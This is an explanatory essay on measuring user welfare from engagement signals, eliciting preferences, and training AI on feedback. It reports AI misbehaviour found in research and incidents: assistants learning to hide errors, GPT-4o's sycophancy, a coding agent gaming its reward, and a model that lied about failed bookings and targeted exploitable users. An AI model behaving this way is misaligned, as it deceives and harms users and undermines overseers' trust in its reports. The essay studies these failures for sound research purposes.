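The gain in value is weak evidence about welfare, because the researchers used loves both to set the weights and to score the results. The gain does suggest that allowing for noise helps. The results for misinformation and site quality are more convincing, since neither measure depends on loves.

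Another problem is that a correlation has no units, whereas the variance of a prediction depends on how common the reaction is. Suppose two reactions are equally correlated with loves and equally predictable relative to their frequency, but one is ten times as common. Predictions of the more common reaction have 100 times the variance, so it gets a hundredth of the weight and a tenth of the influence on the ranking. The theorem would give both reactions equal influence, because it measures faithfulness on the same scale as the predictions. This may partly explain why wows did so well and likes so badly.

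### Inferring value from an anchor

The Facebook test assumed that a "love" reaction shows value. The earlier Twitter study by Milli and colleagues was more careful, because it inferred value from many behaviours, using the "See less often" button as its one trusted anchor.

To see how an anchor works, suppose people value half of all posts and press the button only on posts they don't value. They retweet 2% of the posts on which they press it, so 2% is the retweet rate for unvalued posts. If they retweet 6% of all posts, they must retweet 10% of valued posts, because the two kinds are equally common and their rates must average 6%. A retweeted post then has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being valued.

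This calculation assumes that, among unvalued posts, people retweet the ones they flag as often as the ones they don't. The equivalent assumption is false for clicks, because people often click on a post to find out what it is before they flag it. If they click on 45% of flagged posts and 20% of all posts, the same arithmetic gives valued posts a click rate of −5%.

The Twitter researchers had this trouble when they fitted their models to three days of notifications. A simple model, which assumed that behaviours were related only through their common dependence on value, gave negative probabilities for almost all of them. A better model accounted for people having to open a post before replying to it, but it estimated a 32% chance that a clicked post was valued, below the 50% that the researchers had assumed for all posts. When they also accounted for clicking or opening a post making people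 more likely to press the button, the estimate rose to 65% for clicks and 93% for replies.

The anchor and the data were the same each time, but an assumption about the order in which people do things turned a click from evidence against value into evidence for it.

The method also needed an assumption about how often people click on or open the posts they value. To estimate this rate, the researchers compared notifications chosen by an algorithm with notifications sent at random, assuming that people valued half of the first group and none of the second. The assumption about random notifications is implausible, and the researchers call the approach a heuristic that needs care.

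### Who certifies the anchor?

The logs don't directly show how often people press "See less often" on a post they value. The researchers assumed that people never do this. If people value one in ten of the posts they flag, perhaps because the news was important but upsetting, then with the invented figures above, a retweeted post has a 92% chance of being valued instead of 83%. The data fit both assumptions equally well, but they can rule out some larger errors. If people valued one in five flagged posts, the retweet rate for unvalued posts would have to be negative, which is impossible.

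So the support for an anchor has to come from elsewhere. Milli and colleagues borrow five kinds of evidence from the standards for educational and psychological tests:

- the platform records enough kinds of behaviour to capture value
- people act for the reasons the researchers suppose
- the inferred relationships look right
- the measure agrees with outside measures, such as surveys
- using the measure has good consequences

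The study examined only whether the relationships looked right, such as whether a retweet counted for more than a click. This check is useful for catching blunders, and it exposed the faulty models. But the researchers revised the model after it failed the check, so it is not very surprising that the final version passed.

Evidence about people's reasons can rule out an anchor that looks obvious. Some Twitter users pressed "Favorite" to bookmark a post or to end a conversation, so pressing it was not a clear sign that they valued the post. A team would need to interview users to learn this, however many logs it had.

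Many teams use a survey as the anchor instead. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but a direct reflection of "true satisfaction". But earlier research cited in *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that seeing the site's predicted rating pulls their own ratings towards it. The inconsistency is ordinary noise, which more answers can reduce. The bias from seeing predictions is more serious, because an anchor that partly repeats the system's predictions can't be used to correct them. A team can avoid this bias by hiding the prediction until people have answered.

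Another approach is to rely less on any single anchor. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. For each viewing, the model infers how much the person consumed, how actively they responded and whether the response was positive or negative. The researchers use satisfaction surveys and negative feedback to determine which direction counts as positive, so they don't need to know exactly how often a given signal indicates value. A separate part of the model accounts for behavior that can be predicted from the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session, and the inferred quantities mainly explain the rest. The ranking score leaves out how actively people respond, because an active response can be hostile.

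Chang and colleagues trained the model three times from scratch. Each time, videos that people liked and videos that drew negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the positive–negative scale. In live experiments, the model raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The repeated training shows that the measure is stable, but it could still be wrong in the same way every time. Chang and colleagues also say that their "value" is not long-term value to the user. A viewer could enjoy every video and later regret the time spent watching.

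### Wanting something and being tempted by it

*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that behaviour correlates poorly with people's second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that prediction makes this problem worse, because quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements and so are easier to predict. Their predictions have low variance, which gives them a high weight in the formula unless someone has measured faithfulness well enough to offset it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it identifies a real risk for platforms, which can estimate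 a prediction's variance from their logs but need outside evidence to estimate its faithfulness.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) proposes a way to separate the two motives. It gives each item an "enrichment", its real worth to the person, and a "temptation", its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do. For example, enrichment might make up a quarter of the score behind a choice and three quarters of the score behind a rating, with temptation making up the rest.

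| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Solving the two equations gives enrichment = 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score, so the choice score gets a negative weight. If two videos have the same rating, the one people found harder to resist is probably less enriching. The weights in Milli, Pierson and Garg's formula can never be negative, because the formula assumes that errors in different signals are unrelated. Here, temptation affects both signals. A click can therefore count in a video's favour when it is the only signal, but against the video when the team also has a rating.

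This depends on ratings being more reflective than choices, which is plausible, but the researchers assumed it without testing it. Their recommender beat the alternatives in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. They also tried it on real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation has no effect on the ratings.

The simulations also suggest that a feed's ranking should account for temptation. When the alternatives to the platform were more tempting but less worthwhile, ranking by clicks served people better than ranking by ratings, because people passed over the recommendations based on ratings and did something worse. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. A recommender needs a faithful signal of what is good for people, but it may also need their clicks to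 predict what they will watch.

People who understand how a feed works can make their behaviour a more faithful signal of what benefits them, though doing so burdens them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who benefits more from one type of content but lingers on another. Suppose someone who wants calm music for work listens to ten songs in a row when the app plays pop, but only five when it plays calm music. An app that maximises listening will keep offering pop until the user refuses it more than half the time.

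It would be easier to let users tell the app directly. *Compass* (2026) adds short prompts to a video feed so that people can state what they want on reflection, and it keeps adjusting the feed as their viewing pulls the recommendations away from those preferences. It also reminds people of what they wrote so that they can correct it. Some prompts are less prominent to limit interruptions, since even a good question takes some of the user's attention.

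## When should people be asked, and what can their answers miss?

A survey question takes a little time from everyone who sees it, including the many people who close it without answering. Asking is worthwhile when the answer is likely to improve decisions enough to justify the interruption. But people can report only what they have noticed, so even honest answers from everyone would leave some harms out.

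### What asking costs

The number of people a platform has to ask depends mostly on how small an effect it wants to detect. Suppose one group gets a new version of the video feed and another keeps the old one, and the team asks both groups how well they slept. Let *d* be the true difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, the team needs

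people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 157,000.

Shifts this small can still matter. If half of users sleep badly, a shift of 0.05 raises the share to 52.5%. For a harm that affects 1% of people, a shift of 0.01 raises the share to 1.1%, or another 100,000 people on a platform with 100 million users. Surveys about rare harms, such as Instagram's survey of bad experiences, therefore need many answers to show whether a product change made things worse.

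Most people don't answer. If 5% do, the team has to show the question to 252,000 people to get 6,300 answers in each of the two groups. If answering takes 30 seconds and closing the question takes two, people spend a total of 105 hours answering it and 133 hours closing it.

Low participation is a problem even with willing readers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that emails a daily selection of Associated Press articles to subscribers who have agreed to be research subjects. The team needs surveys because many subscribers read only the headlines, so clicks are weak evidence of whether they liked the selection. It sends one short survey a week, with a single question for each concept. Even so, the team reports "very low engagement" with the surveys and is considering paying people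 to complete them.

People who answer may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Suppose half the users of both versions of the feed are satisfied and 5% of users answer. If the new version raises the response rate among satisfied users to 5.5%, the share of satisfied answers rises from 50% to 52.4%. That is almost the whole 0.05 shift the team was looking for, even though users are no more satisfied than before. A team can check for this by making a much greater effort to get answers from a small random sample, using payment and reminders, and comparing those answers with the rest.

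Keeping surveys short also makes them slow. POPROX rotates its questions over a five-week cycle, so a team using a similar schedule might wait more than a month to see whether an answer had changed, and a harmful feature would stay in place during that time.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An AI agent working for one person faces the same decision on a smaller scale. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have hated but didn't think to rule out.

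Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance the traveller minds the layover, that minding it would be as bad as losing $120, and that a better flight costs $50 more. If the agent doesn't ask, it should buy the cheaper ticket, for an expected loss of $36 (0.3 × $120). If it asks, it pays the extra $50 only when the traveller minds, for an expected loss of $15 (0.3 × $50). Asking is therefore worth $21, and few people would find one question as bad as losing $21. If the chance were 5%, asking would be worth only $3.50. An agent that asked about every detail of such low value, such as the seat or the meal, would soon be more trouble than booking the flight oneself.

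### Asking what a robot may change

The flight calculation needs a probability that the traveller minds. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) developed a way to choose questions without such a probability in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their example, a robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Some routes dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors, and the robot doesn't know which of these side effects its user would object to.

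The robot sorts the building's features into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. It may interrupt the user once to ask about a fixed number of features. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise, so a badly chosen question can leave the robot slow but not unsafe.

It first works out which features could be worth asking about:

1. Plan the best route as if every unknown feature were free, and list the unknown features that this route changes.
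2. Lock some of the listed features, plan again, and add any further unknown features that the new route changes.
3. Repeat until the list stops growing and the robot has dealt with every combination of features on it.

The quickest route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the robot would move box A and open an inner door. If box A is also locked, it would move box B instead, and if both boxes are locked, it would open the door and walk around them. The list therefore contains the carpet, the door and the two boxes. The building has another box and another closed door, but the best route never changes them, whatever the user allows, so asking about them would waste the user's time. The four listed features have 16 combinations, and a shortcut lets the robot skip 11 of them.

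The robot then has to choose among the listed features. Suppose it can ask about two, and the routes take these invented times:

| What the route changes | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Carpet | 5 |
| Box A and door | 7 |
| Box B and door | 8 |
| Door | 10 |
| Nothing | 20 |

For each possible question, the robot looks for the situation in which asking the best alternative instead would have saved the most time. That time is the regret for asking the original question.

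| Features in the question | Worst situation | Time taken | Time with the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only box A and the door are free | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Carpet and either box | Only box A and the door are free | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Door and either box | Only the carpet is free | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Both boxes | Only the carpet is free | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door because that question has the smallest maximum regret. This makes sense, since permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door.

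Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated floors, each with ten carpets in random places. It always found the question with the smallest maximum regret, and it was much faster than checking every possible question. A simpler method, which builds the question greedily, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few features, but fell further behind when the robot could ask about four of the ten relevant features.

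A robot that minimises the worst case will ask about the carpet even if almost everyone objects to dirty carpets, because it ignores how likely each answer is. The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly what its actions change and has a complete list of features. If the list leaves out a vase, the robot has no reason to protect it or ask about it.

The robot sometimes has no safe route until it gets permission to change something. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions needed in that case to find a safe route or prove that none exists. In one example, both possible routes change feature 1, and each also changes one other feature. The robot has a 50% chance of being allowed to change feature 1 and a 60% chance for each of the others. It asks 2.24 questions on average if it starts with the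 one most likely to get a "yes", but only 1.7 if it starts with feature 1, because a "no" there rules out both routes. An assistant that needs several permissions should likewise start with the one that all its plans depend on.

### Asking over a long period

An answer about layovers could also help with the traveller's next ten trips, so asking can be much more valuable than one booking suggests, though it is hard to calculate how much more. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that find out how well an action turned out only if they ask, where each request reduces their total reward. Even in a bandit problem, where a system repeatedly picks from a few options with unknown rewards, computing the long-term value of that information is intractable, so the paper proposes rules of thumb. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*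 (Schulze and Evans, 2018) uses a planning method that simulates possible sequences of actions to decide when to ask.

A system that can ask repeatedly also needs a rule for when to stop. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proposes stopping once the largest possible regret from acting on the answers so far has dropped to an acceptable level.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) examines how several common strategies perform over a very long time. At each step, the agent either takes one of *N* actions or asks a person about one of them. Each action has an average reward between 0 and 1 that depends on its outcome and on what the person wants, but the agent never sees the reward it receives. Asking a question reduces the total reward by 1. Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with always taking the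 best action. Under a good strategy, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Thompson sampling, a popular method for ordinary bandit problems, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking always lowers the reward by 1, so it is never the best action in itself. The agent therefore never asks and keeps choosing actions at random forever.

Asking on a fixed schedule fails for a different reason. An agent that asks every hundredth step loses at least 0.01 per step on average, however much it already knows. An agent that asks many questions at the start and then stops for good avoids this continuing loss, but it may settle on the wrong action and never find out. In simulations with 16 actions, such agents often missed the best action even after trying every action and every question 100 times.

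Information-directed sampling avoids these problems by minimising a ratio at each step:

(expected shortfall)² ÷ information gained.

Suppose the agent's best-looking action has an expected shortfall of 0.3 and the agent would learn nothing from it. Asking a question has a shortfall of 1.6, which is the penalty of 1 for asking plus the reward of 0.6 that the best action would have brought. The ratio is lowest if the agent asks with probability 0.3 ÷ (1.6 − 0.3), or 23%. When the agent has learned enough to reduce the action's shortfall to 0.05, the probability falls to about 3%. The agent asks less as it becomes more certain, but it doesn't stop altogether while it has something to gain.

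Jeon and Van Roy prove that total regret under this method grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of steps. In their simulations, it grew roughly with the square root of *T*, so 100 times as many steps led to about ten times the total regret and a tenth of the regret per step.

In the model, people's preferences never change. If they do change, old answers go out of date and a regular survey becomes much easier to justify. A platform that surveys a few thousand people about their well-being every quarter is also checking whether something new has gone wrong, so it isn't making the mistake the theorem describes.

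### Choices or instructions?

A system can learn what someone wants by asking them to describe it or by observing which options they choose. Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in an online experiment with 267 people. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a sure payment and a chance of a larger one, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. Real money depended on the agents' decisions, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

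| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions. Two from easy questions, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, brought accuracy to only 68%. A few well-chosen comparisons may therefore be a quicker substitute for a long form.

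The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, so text can convey this information, but people had trouble putting it into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. People whose choices departed most often from standard economic theory had the most trouble, perhaps because their preferences took more explaining.

The better method varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang let them pick the agent that would act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing. So a team that lets users pick a method can't assume they have picked the right one. The team could instead test both methods on a few more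 of each user's choices and keep whichever predicts those choices better.

The experiment scores both methods by how well they predict choices, which is reasonable for lotteries but less so for a video feed. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences become unclear when temptation makes their choices differ from their stated wishes. A system that has information about both needs a rule for when they conflict, and models differ in what they do without one. When past choices and written instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

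### How language models decide what to ask

A chatbot can interview people instead of giving everyone the same form. The developer then lets a language model choose the questions, and different models choose differently. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) asked 11 models to judge whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. The correlations between pairs of models' judgments mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6.

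They then simulated interviews about people's views on controversial subjects. At each of 100 steps, a model scored seven possible views to ask about, and the simulation pursued the highest-scoring one. The most focused model covered 23 topics on average and the broadest covered 45, while random selection covered 33. None of the models was told to go broad or deep. In an interview about well-being, a similar difference could determine whether the chatbot learns a lot about someone's sleep or a little about sleep, money and friends.

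Models also didn't reliably avoid repeating themselves. When the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its average score from 0.82 to 0.26 for views very similar to ones the person had already confirmed. Without that sentence, the interview history made almost no difference to the score. Some smaller models hardly changed their scores even with that sentence. Repeated questions try people's patience, so a developer should test for repetition before letting a model interview thousands of people.

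The simulated people had a 50% chance of confirming each view, regardless of what it was, so the study shows which questions models tend to choose but not whether they learn more from real people.

### Answers from people who don't know yet

People sometimes have to answer before they know enough to have a settled view. A user who has never tried a bedtime limit can only guess how much it would help. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) ask in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* whether a survey can reveal what people would want if they had taken the trouble to inform themselves.

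Their proposal takes an ordinary survey in which people have money at stake in their answers and adds a step before it. Each person first predicts the average answer and earns a bonus for accuracy. A large enough bonus makes it worth learning about the product, because anything that sways many people's answers also helps to predict the average. People keep learning until their remaining mistakes are unrelated to one another. Those mistakes cancel out in a large sample, so the average answer approaches the average that fully informed people would give.

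This result depends on people settling into a favourable pattern of behaviour, although the method still offers a weaker guarantee if they don't. It also assumes that the organiser can recruit and pay as many people as it likes. The method works for averages, but Camara and colleagues prove that no method can offer similar guarantees for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. A platform that wants to know how many users a feature would seriously harm may have the same difficulty, because this is also a count of people past a threshold. A slower but simpler approach is to let a random group use the feature for a month and then ask them.

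### Judging from what is visible

People who rate a video feed haven't seen the videos it left out, and people who rate a chatbot's advice on the evening they get it don't yet know how it will turn out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when developers use judgements made with such incomplete information in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer.

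In their model, a person sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest and judges the whole on that basis. Standard RLHF doesn't account for what the person didn't see. With enough comparisons, it trains the system to do whatever looks best to the person, which may differ from what is best.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so when the log is silent, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure the user knows about −5, a hidden failure −8 and skipping the installation 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed and that, when the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the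 step. The user then values a silent log at −2 on average.

| What the assistant does | True value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2.0 |

Training on this user's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. Honesty would look better to the user only if they believed that hidden failures caused more than 62.5% of silent logs.

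Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the system makes people overestimate it by more, so it looks better. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the system makes people underestimate it by less, but does worse work to achieve this. Suppose a different program installs silently when all goes well. A silent success is worth 10, but it looks worth 6 because the user thinks silence means success only 60% of the time. If the assistant prints a long log that proves the success but annoys the user, the result is worth 8 and looks worth 8. Training therefore favours the long log, even though the result is worth 2 less than a silent success. More suspicion from users would discourage hiding errors, but it would also encourage pointless reports.

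According to Theorem 4.5, if this kind of training favours behaviour that isn't truly the best and rejects behaviour that is, at least one of these problems must occur. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It holds because a behaviour's apparent value equals its true value, plus the person's average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. If the trained behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, then either the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification.

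Lang and colleagues note that a person who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not be fooled on average. Users who catch an assistant hiding errors may get somewhat closer to this. But they would need to know how often the assistant hides errors, and they can't count the errors that stay hidden.

### What remains unknown when the blind spot is known

A developer who knows what users believe about silent logs can try to correct for what they don't see, by treating their feedback in training as a judgement on those beliefs instead of on the facts. This works in some cases, including the example with the long log, where the corrected feedback contains enough information to recover what the user values.

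In the example with hidden errors, even a perfect model of the user's beliefs isn't enough to infer their values from feedback. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the feedback reflects only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the user thinks the cases are equally likely and values both at 10. They would give the same feedback if they valued success at 0 with errors shown and at 20 with errors suppressed. A system that inferred the second set of values would suppress errors.

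Lang and colleagues prove the general rule in Theorem 5.2. Two sets of values produce the same feedback if, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, the difference between them averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person sees. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. In small simulated tests of four cases, standard training failed every time. Training that allowed for the user's limited view found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

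The missing information has to come from another source. The researchers suggest mixing cheap judgements from people who see part of the record with expensive ones from people who see all of it. For a chatbot that gives advice, a developer could ask some users again after a month. Both remedies cost more per answer, but a developer can learn more from a few answers by people who know what happened than from millions of quick ratings. A platform can also measure the outcome directly, for example by checking whether the software runs.

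### Can an assistant have good reasons to hide things?

The assistant that hides its errors has picked up a goal its user doesn't share. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants would ever limit what the user sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects but given the user a more informative view, in Blackwell's sense. They find three reasons such an assistant might interfere.

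The assistant may know something it has no direct way to say. Suppose it knows which hotels on a list are scams but can only show or hide each hotel's details. Hiding the scams' details removes some information, but a user who understands the pattern learns which hotels to avoid.

This seems to contradict the rule that more information can't hurt a good decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole pattern of behaviour instead of one action at a time. They prove that there is always a best solution in which the overall pattern doesn't interfere, even if some single actions do.

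An assistant may also hide information to find out what the user likes. If it conceals the prices of two meals, the user's choice reveals which one they would rather eat. Giving people an easy way to state their preferences removes this reason for hiding information.

The last reason is that people make mistakes. If a user chooses worse from 40 options than from five, a helpful assistant may show only five. Letting the user state preferences doesn't solve this, because the user still has trouble choosing. In the researchers' experimental model, when the assistant hid information to send a message, the user also lost information they could have used. The assistant had a stronger incentive to do this when it had more information that the user lacked.

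A user cannot tell whether an assistant left out 35 options to be helpful or to conceal a mistake. A designer who allows this kind of filtering should record everything the assistant leaves out and have someone other than the user check a sample of it.

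## When is it better for the system not to have a signal?

People can safely tell almost anything to an assistant whose goals exactly match theirs. Few systems meet that condition, and a system with a different goal may use what it learns against them.

Suppose a feed maximises minutes watched, and 30% of its users are vulnerable tonight, perhaps because they are lonely. Every user would watch a neutral video for 10 minutes and gain 1 unit of welfare. Vulnerable users would watch a bait video for 14 minutes and lose 5 units, while everyone else would stop after 4 minutes with no change in welfare.

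If the feed can't identify vulnerable users, it has to show everyone the same video. Bait would average 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7 minutes of viewing, less than the neutral video's 10, so everyone gets the neutral video. If the feed can identify vulnerable users, it shows them bait and shows everyone else the neutral video. Average viewing then rises from 10 minutes to 11.2, and average welfare falls from 1 to −0.8.

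The feed could also include a supportive video that any user would watch for 8 minutes, with a welfare value of 3 for vulnerable users and 0 for others. A feed that maximises minutes never shows this video, but one that maximises welfare shows it to vulnerable users once it can identify them.

| What the feed maximises | Can it tell who is vulnerable? | What vulnerable users see | Average minutes | Average welfare |
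|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | No | Neutral video | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Minutes | Yes | Bait | 11.2 | −0.8 |
| Welfare | No | Neutral video | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Welfare | Yes | Supportive video | 9.4 | 1.6 |

The same signal leaves users 1.8 worse off under one objective and 0.6 better off under the other. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that more information won't hurt the decision-maker by its own objective, and here the feed's choice affects the users.

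Most real objectives mix viewing time and welfare. Suppose the feed's objective treats one unit of welfare as worth *w* minutes of viewing. If *w* is below two thirds, vulnerable users get bait and the signal does harm. If *w* is between two thirds and 1, they get the neutral video, as they would have without the signal. Above 1, they get the supportive video. The signal can therefore be safe to share even if the objective is imperfect, but the team has to know roughly how much viewing time the system will trade for welfare. If the team can't tell whether *w* is 0.5 or 1.5, it should share the signal only if it is at least 75% confident in the higher figure, because the possible loss is three times the possible gain.

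### Training on approval

The system uses vulnerability as an input in this example. Maximising signals of approval, such as a thumbs-up, causes a different problem, because the system can learn to win approval it hasn't earned.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began a full rollback three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to raise. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI first explained that it had "focused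 too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' reaction. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, among other things. The model had just been trained to raise those ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model was good.

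This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so the assessment doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Ratings also miss harm that people don't notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave these interactions a thumbs-up more often than average, even when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that they had acted against their own values.

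These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Developers also rarely train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer, on 360 invented prompts. Using the model to select replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

Training on users' reactions can still improve a product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of three versions of a chatbot, each with at least a million prompts. The more heavily training weighted predicted "love" reactions, the more of these reactions users left. But the version with the heaviest weighting also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

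Cursor trains its coding agent on how users respond to its work. In one trial, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Edit survival is arguably a more faithful signal than a thumbs-up, but Cursor warns that models trained this way are especially prone to finding tricks that earn reward. According to a daily.dev summary, Cursor's agent learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores and to ask needless questions to put off difficult edits.

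### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

People don't seem to like flattery very much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded replies in three large datasets of human preferences. In the dataset with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest tied. In the dataset with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right.

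The way developers collect preferences also affects how much those preferences favour agreeable replies. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, disfavoured it by 2.3 points.

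Optimising hard can turn even a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic if replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't.

Suppose a model endorses a mistaken belief in 30% of its replies, and those replies receive a reward of 0.6 while all others receive 0.5. A common form of training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.1/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Endorsement rises to 34% with *β* = 0.5 and to 76% with *β* = 0.05, although people's preferences are the same in both cases.

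Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement. In this case, a penalty of 0.1 keeps endorsement at 30%. But a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right, so the developer needs a way to tell when a user is wrong.

### Finding the people who can be exploited

Optimising a system for approval rewards it for working out whose approval is easy to win. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training collected new ratings and retrained the model on the best and worst conversations. The conversations covered therapy-style support, bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

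When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraged people who wanted to take drugs. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

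A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its replies, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It does have a user's conversation, and sometimes their history, which it can use to tailor its tricks to that person. Personal data is therefore riskier in a system that also trains on approval.

The experiment had no real users, and 2% was a setting rather than an estimate of how many people are exploitable. It shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of exploitable users if the ratings reward it for doing so.

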